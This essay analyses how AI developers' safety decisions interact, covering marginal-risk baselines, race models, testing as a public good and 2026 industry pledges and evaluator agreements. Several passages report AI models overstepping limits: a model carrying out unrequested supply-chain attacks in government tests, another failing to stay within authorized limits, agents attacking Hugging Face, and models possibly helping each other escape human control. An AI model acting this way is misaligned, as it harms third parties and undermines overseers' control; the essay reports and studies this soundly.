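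Williams and colleagues think safety standards could erode in two ways even if every company assessed its own effect correctly. In a "race to the bottom", one developer abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. In the "boiling frog" case, standards slip gradually as each company makes a small concession that looks reasonable by itself, and nobody notices how far the total risk has risen.

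They also compare the developers to mining companies. Suppose a man works in five asbestos mines, each run by a different company, and none of the companies protects him. Exposure at any two mines is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer, so each company can truthfully say that he would have fallen ill without it. At least four of the five would have had to protect him to prevent the illness. Yet some courts would hold every company liable. When several parties contribute to a harm, these courts don't require proof that it would have been avoided without the defendant's conduct.

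This doesn't prove each company had a moral reason to protect him, since courts may have good grounds for not letting five careless companies excuse one another. But the prospect of such a judgment gives each company a financial reason to take precautions whatever the others do, and if they all take precautions, nobody falls ill. Williams and colleagues add, without offering a full legal analysis, that an AI company might be especially exposed to liability if it weakened a safeguard because a competitor had done so, since it could hardly claim the risk was unforeseeable.

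### Baselines that move

A slow increase in risk is easy to miss if the baseline rises with it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) defines a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It warns that under a post-AI baseline, each new model may look safe while the combined risk from all of them becomes unacceptable.

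If twenty releases each raise the existing risk by 5%, the final risk is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, times the initial risk.

| Number of releases | Increase over the previous release | Risk relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 2 | 5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 5% | 1.63 |
| 20 | 5% | 2.65 |

Suppose twenty successive releases each raise the risk by 5%, and companies forbid any release that raises it by more than 10%. All twenty are acceptable if companies compare each model with the one before it. If they compare with the starting point instead, the second release already breaks the rule, because 1.05² is 1.1025. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of exponential growth, especially with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company can't effectively withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, as it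 could if the model ran only on its own servers.

The second premise of the no-difference argument is false in this example, since every release adds some risk and these additions make up the whole increase. The twentieth release adds the most, about 13% of the original risk. But a company deciding about the twentieth release can't undo the other nineteen by refusing. To see what its own choice will change, it has to compare the new model with what is already available. Judging whether the world has become too dangerous requires the fixed baseline. The paper on baselines recommends that developers say which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

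Several companies have in effect used both a fixed baseline and a comparison with rivals. According to METR, OpenAI's policy is to check whether a model would help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon more than the tools of 2021 would, and Google's is to compare against a baseline without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, a dangerous capability still counts as dangerous after a rival releases it. But the clauses about rivals may then allow the company to release that capability with weaker safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with the practice in most mature safety-critical industries, where the risk remaining after safeguards must be acceptable by a stable standard.

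The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that included all six companies in 2025, sees problems with both approaches. It acknowledges that marginal comparisons can produce "risk creep" and that an irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone. But it says that a standard fixed in 2023 could handicap careful developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

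### The tenth model

The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* criticizes the idea of marginal risk using the example of a pathogen laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. The author thinks similar risks at other laboratories would be a poor excuse. Whether the laboratory would in fact add little to the total risk depends on how the risks combine.

Releasing a risky AI model can add substantial expected harm even if other developers have already released similar ones. Suppose ten models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of the first nine does so is 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.65%. The tenth raises this to 9.56%, adding about 0.91 percentage points, nearly as much as it would have added alone. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, releasing the tenth model adds more than 9,000 expected deaths.

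Misuse may work differently. A tenth tool for designing a weapon may add almost nothing if nine equally good ones are already available to everyone who wants one. It can add more if some attackers don't know about every tool or can't use it. If an attacker has an independent chance *p* of finding and using each tool, and needs only one, the tenth adds *p*(1 − *p*)⁹ to the attacker's chance of success. The same formula applies to the ten models if *p* is the chance that each causes a catastrophe.

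| Case | Chance for each model | Chance from the first nine | Added by the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent catastrophe | 1% | 8.65% | 0.91 points |
| Tools that are hard to find | 10% | 61.3% | 3.9 points |
| Tools that are easy to find | 50% | 99.8% | 0.1 points |
| Tools that everyone can find | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Only the last two rows resemble Parfit's gunmen. A commenter on the post imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing disaster. Two of them bring the total risk to 96%, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points. The no-difference argument is therefore most accurate when the others are almost certain to cause the disaster anyway, so it would do little to reassure people if a developer used it.

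Real risks may not be independent. If ten companies train their models in similar ways, the same flaw may appear in all of them, and the tenth then adds less than 0.91 points. If the models can help one another escape human control, the tenth may add more.

Far fewer than ten companies may be able to build the most capable models. If only three can, and each model carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is 2.97%. If one company holds back, the risk falls to 1.99%, a reduction of about a third. In the case of misuse, the first company to develop a capability can't argue that a rival already offers it. It can argue that a rival soon will, but if that takes six months, then by the formula for replacement, withholding the capability prevents six months of attacks.

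### The case against acting alone

Many developers don't claim that their effect is negligible. A commenter on *Marginal risk is BS* says that people work on advanced AI because they think their own contribution improves the odds of a good future. This is a better argument than claiming a negligible effect, and it resembles the case for George taking the weapons job to keep out a more zealous chemist.

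Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Suppose that two careless companies each have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that a careful one has a 1% chance but would make discoveries that cut the others' risk to 2% each. If the careful company continues, the total risk is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98), or 4.9%. If it pauses, the total risk is 1 − (0.97 × 0.97), or 5.9%. Pausing would therefore make a catastrophe more likely, and many people would think it wrong for the company to do that just to avoid causing one itself.

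Other considerations support the developers. A company can't have a duty to provide security that is impossible without a government's help. Fairness gives it little reason to bear a heavy burden that no competitor shares. It may also be more honest to withdraw a promise in advance than to leave it in place until it becomes too hard to keep. And a company that pauses alone might persuade nobody, since tests can't yet show clearly which models are dangerous.

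The result depends on how much the careful company's research reduces its rivals' risk. If it reduced each rival's risk only from 3% to 2.8%, the total with the company in the race would be 6.5%, and the company would do better to leave. The break-even point is a reduction to about 2.5%. Nobody can measure such figures, and the company has a large financial interest in the answer. If it uses words like "small" and "meaningful" instead of numbers, it can reach whatever conclusion it prefers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that all twelve companies it assessed scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept.

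A company that wrongly believes it is the careful one can make the same argument. If three developers each think the other two are more reckless, all three will keep going. Like Pinkert's two factory owners, each will be right that the others won't stop. A conditional commitment is a sensible way out if its conditions could realistically be met.

Anthropic's argument is mainly about pausing development. A company can withhold one dangerous capability while it keeps training, studying and selling new models. It loses the customers who want that capability, but it can still stay at the frontier. So even if Anthropic is right about pausing, it doesn't follow that a developer should release a dangerous capability because a rival might.

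### What happened in 2026

OpenAI made this kind of choice with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026 it said Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability, which its policy reserves for new kinds of threat "with no ready precedent". It began releasing the model two days later, but Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

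The UK's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. These figures reflect the model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, but they suggest that an unfiltered Astra would have added more than a negligible risk to that posed by OpenAI's existing models.

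OpenAI's nearest rivals did not obviously rush to supply the capability it had withheld. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, a strong general model, on 22 September, but the launch doesn't show that customers could use the model for the cyberattacks that Astra refuses to help with. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access.

OpenAI also held back a whole model. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. A model that exceeds its limits can do damage whether or not a rival's model does too, so this risk is more like the ten independent chances of catastrophe than the tenth copy of a tool. Google's announcement came only two days after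 the report and was probably not a response to it.

Two months later, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI's example may have made this easier, but so may the AI security incidents of that summer and the growing calls for a coordinated slowdown. The sequence doesn't prove that restraint spreads, but it is evidence against assuming that whenever one leading developer withholds something, another will immediately release it.

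OpenAI has said that it plans to widen access to Astra and loosen its cyber safeguards over time, so it has chosen a delay. How much harm the delay prevents will depend partly on whether maintainers of vulnerable software use the time to fix it.

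## Paying for AI safety testing when others do not

Testing an advanced AI model for dangerous behaviour costs money and delays its release. A developer whose competitors skip the tests may wonder whether its own are worthwhile, since the public will be exposed to the other models anyway. The value of its testing depends on how the developers' efforts combine. The competitors' neglect can make that testing nearly worthless, hardly affect its value, or even give the developer a stronger reason to test.

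### Sums, weakest links and best shots

A public good is something everyone can benefit from, including people who contributed nothing to it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of individual contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides, and under the best-shot rule, as much as the largest provides. The table shows how much three developers provide under each rule if they contribute 1, 2 and 6 units of effort.

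| Rule | Amount provided | Safety example | Value of one developer's effort if the others make none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | Each model might cause an accident of its own | Almost as high as if they did |
| Weakest link | 1 | Thieves need only one leaked copy of a dangerous model | Close to zero |
| Best shot | 6 | One published test method is available to everyone | High, because nobody else will supply it |

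The sum rule fits accidents only roughly, because a catastrophe can't happen twice, but small risks nearly add up. Under the weakest-link rule, testing the most secure company's defences protects nobody until the others improve theirs, because a thief can steal an equally dangerous model from one of them. The best-shot rule fits inventing a test method, because a second, slightly worse method adds little, but it doesn't fit running the test, because a published method protects people only from the models of developers who use it.

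Self-interested people should free ride least under the weakest-link rule, where anyone who contributes less than the others gets less himself. They should free ride most under the best-shot rule, where each can hope that somebody else will pay. Harrison and Hirshleifer found this pattern in experiments reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*. A developer that wants a good test method to exist may therefore have to pay for it alone.

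### Where a reduction in risk does most good

Suppose three developers have independent risks of 1%, 2% and 10% of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.90), or about 12.7%. The table shows what happens if one of them halves its risk by testing its models and fixing the problems it finds.

| Developer that halves its risk | Total risk afterwards | Reduction in percentage points |
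|---|---|---|
| None | 12.68% | 0 |
| The most careful (1% to 0.5%) | 12.24% | 0.44 |
| The middle one (2% to 1%) | 11.79% | 0.89 |
| The least careful (10% to 5%) | 7.83% | 4.85 |

If the most careful developer had no rivals, halving its risk would lower the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. With two careless rivals, the reduction is still 0.44 points, because its precautions make no difference only if one of the others causes a catastrophe anyway, which has an 11.8% chance of happening. So in this case the others' failure to test is a poor excuse for not testing, even though they are responsible for nearly all of the danger.

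By the same figures, the most careful developer may be spending its money in the wrong place. Eliminating its own risk would lower the total by 0.88 points. It could achieve the same reduction by helping the least careful developer cut its risk from 10% to 9.1%, which is probably much easier. Helping a rival can also be worthwhile under the weakest-link rule. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*, studied a model in which contributors don't know one another's costs, and found that everybody benefits when even one contributor's likely costs fall.

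*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) lists several forms such help could take. Developers could test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, tell each other about accidents and near misses, or share computing power for safety work so that smaller companies don't have to skimp on it. OpenAI goes further in its charter, promising to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. But the calculation suggests that the careless developer needs help most.

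That developer may not want help, or may use the money it saves to build more powerful models sooner. American antitrust law is also an obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors, especially agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that the possibility of an investigation may deter companies even from lawful collaboration. Sharing a test method is probably easier to defend than agreeing to delay a product.

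### An early model of the race

The three-developer calculation treats each company's risk as fixed, but competition may make a company careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early formal account of how this could happen.

In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't care whose AI succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

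Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. At the equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice, these two effects balance:

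*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. Two bitter enemies with *µ* = 1 therefore choose a safety level of 1/2, and five choose 1/5. Adding teams or enmity makes disaster more likely, and it becomes less likely when capability counts for more relative to cutting corners.

The model became known for the less obvious result that information can be dangerous. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams.

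| Enmity and range of capability | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to cut corners. In this model, ignorance is always at least as safe as either kind of knowledge. But once teams know their own capabilities, telling them about one another's can lower the risk (last row). So the model doesn't support secrecy in general, and Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

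The equilibrium describes what rivals will do, but one of them may have reason to act differently. Suppose one of the two enemies who each choose a safety level of 1/2 comes to care only about avoiding disaster, while the other doesn't change. Taking every precaution would leave the first team with only a 12.5% chance of winning, but it would still lower the risk of disaster from 50% to 43.75%. Its best choice is a safety level of 5/6, which lowers the risk to 42.6%. It should skip a few precautions to improve its chance of beating its more careless rival, but far fewer than the rival skips.

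The model leaves out much that matters to real companies. In the model, only one team wins, so a losing team's precautions protect nobody, whereas in reality several companies sell advanced AI at once. Precautions in the model also only slow a team down, although real customers may pay more for a product they can trust.

### Newer models and an experiment

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers what happens when customers do care about safety. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the agencies money. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety training and negotiates a fee with each firm, and then the firms decide how much training to add. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more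 on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little, because a safer model also benefits others and the supplier can't recover all of that benefit in fees.

This result counts against the idea that competition always erodes safety, but Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and covers only errors that become rarer with more training data. A travel agency bears the losses from its chatbot's bad advice, but it would bear only a small part of the harm from a pandemic. In the model, minimum safety standards raise safety spending, though strict ones cut profits and could drive the supplier out of the market.

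*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a catastrophe may not restrain developers, even if it would ruin them too. In its model, companies race to deploy first however large the catastrophe would be. This could happen if a company is sure that somebody will deploy, and that the disaster would be equally likely and equally bad for it whoever did. Its expected loss from the disaster would then be the same whether or not it deployed, so the disaster wouldn't affect its decision. This is the no-difference argument restated in terms of profit, and it depends on the assumption that the company can't affect what its rivals do.

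*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects that assumption, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when restraint could spread in the same way. In their model, two firms advance a technology until they choose to stop, and the further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If that risk is high enough compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends at a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

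If trust is so low that each firm thinks its rival is probably a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At moderate levels of trust, better information can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to see the other stop first.

A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of it. Firms race if the risk is low and keep pace with safety research out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria, so what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. Keeping pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that speeds up can gain a longer lead before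 its rival responds. These papers are about speed rather than testing, but they apply to tests that take months and delay a release.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed how people behave in a race like this. They analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online, who each played a company competing against one other. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The leader at the end won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. Only a player who chose Unsafe every time faced the maximum chance of a setback, which was 10%,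 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers registered two hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict the choice either. Further analysis showed that players responded to their opponents. Among players who were level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

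The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, but the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these are associations found after the fact, and that the players risked only their own winnings, not harm to the public. The experiment gives some reason to think that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another. If so, a developer that tests may affect its rivals' models as well as its own, provided they can see what it is doing.

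### Commitments that depend on what others do

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. According to Fudenberg and Koh, he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that this would be better for the world but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

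A conditional commitment, like the contract Pinkert suggested for arms dealers, is one way around this problem. Suppose that three developers could each spend $100 million on testing and repairing their security, and that this would prevent $1 billion of harm if all three did it and none otherwise. If a developer thinks that each of the others has an independent 20% chance of doing so, its own spending has only a 4% chance of making a difference. The expected benefit is $40 million, which is less than the cost. Under a contract that takes effect only when all three have signed, the developer pays nothing unless the others pay too. At the same odds, signing has an expected cost of $4 million and an expected benefit of $40 million. The same is true for each developer, so all three have a good reason to sign.

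Such a contract suits security against theft much better than testing for accidents. The most careful of the three developers in the earlier example lowers the total risk by 0.44 points when it tests alone. If it promised to test only when both rivals did, it would give up that reduction whenever either refused. Such conditions can also be too demanding to meet, and Anthropic's promise to match its competitors may be an example. A sensible developer would run any test that is worthwhile alone, whatever its rivals do, and offer to take further measures only if others take them too.

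Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed tying such promises to test results, so that developers would pause when a model was found to have dangerous capabilities and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. They described four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily, under public pressure, or make an agreement to pause. They could also all hire the same auditor and pause if any of their models failed, or the law could require them to test and pause. In each version, someone must check whether a company has run its tests and acted on them, which outsiders usually can't see.

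### The employees' letter and the evaluator pledges

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". When thezvi wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories warned that companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They did not ask any company to stop by itself.

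Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the evaluators would check whether the company was following its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei also called for companies and democratic governments to agree on common standards and limits, and for coordination with other countries. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that their access would be permanent.

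OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day. He said evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and promised that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published in November, that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations on 16 November, and thezvi describes the agreements in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

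| Organization | What it will examine at OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
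| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are serious investigations by credible organizations, but they fall short of what Altman promised. thezvi points out that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and can talk only to certain people, and that none has the job of checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. They may have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support them on this point.

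Anthropic's move probably affected OpenAI's pledge. Altman made the pledge within hours, said he agreed with Amodei and adopted the specific idea of employee-like access. But both companies had other reasons to move in this direction. Both had endorsed the employees' letter and had seen OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face that summer. Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks. Anthropic may therefore have influenced the timing and wording of OpenAI's pledge more than its decision to let outsiders in.

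The link to the November agreements is even weaker. OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge when it presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed on 29 September. Amodei's proposal may have influenced the accord too, but nobody has shown that it did.

Amodei thinks this kind of influence is common and calls it a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from the head of a company that benefits from the story. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. thezvi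 also objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race for powerful AI while it encourages them to be careful. Amodei concedes that a leading company has more influence on others but also speeds up the whole field.

Even a modest influence on other developers could reduce risk more than a company's own testing does directly. Suppose that when the most careful of the three developers halves its 1% risk, the chance that the least careful one will halve its 10% risk rises by ten percentage points. On average, that influence lowers the total risk by another 0.49 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.44 points from the careful company's own improvement. A company can have this influence only if others can see and copy its testing, which is a good reason to publish its methods and results.

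### Reasons for a developer whose rivals do not test

For risks that are roughly independent, expected effects can give a developer a strong reason to test even if others do not. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, lowering its probability by 0.44 percentage points prevents about 4,400 expected deaths. If testing and repairs cost $50 million, that is about $11,000 per life. But the whole benefit would disappear if the customers lost through delay all went to the least careful company and this raised that company's risk from 10% to 10.5%. A two-week test is unlikely to have this effect, but a year's delay might. Where the harm depends on the weakest link, the developer would usually do better to spend its money on a rival's defences or on lobbying for a common standard. Amodei now proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators at every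 leading company.

Fairness gives a developer little reason to test when none of its rivals do. If two developers test, and the public trusts AI products partly as a result, a third that skips the tests is free riding and owes a similar effort.

Skipping tests is harder to justify under rule-based theories. The maxim "skip the tests if my rivals will" has the same weakness as "release a risky capability if a rival is about to." Rule consequentialism makes an exception for useless sacrifices, but that exception doesn't cover a developer whose own model might cause an accident, so the best code of rules would very probably require the developer to test.

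American courts similarly judge negligence by what precautions were reasonable, not just by what competitors customarily do, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability*. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat at fault for having no working radio receiver, even though most other tugs had none either, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one.
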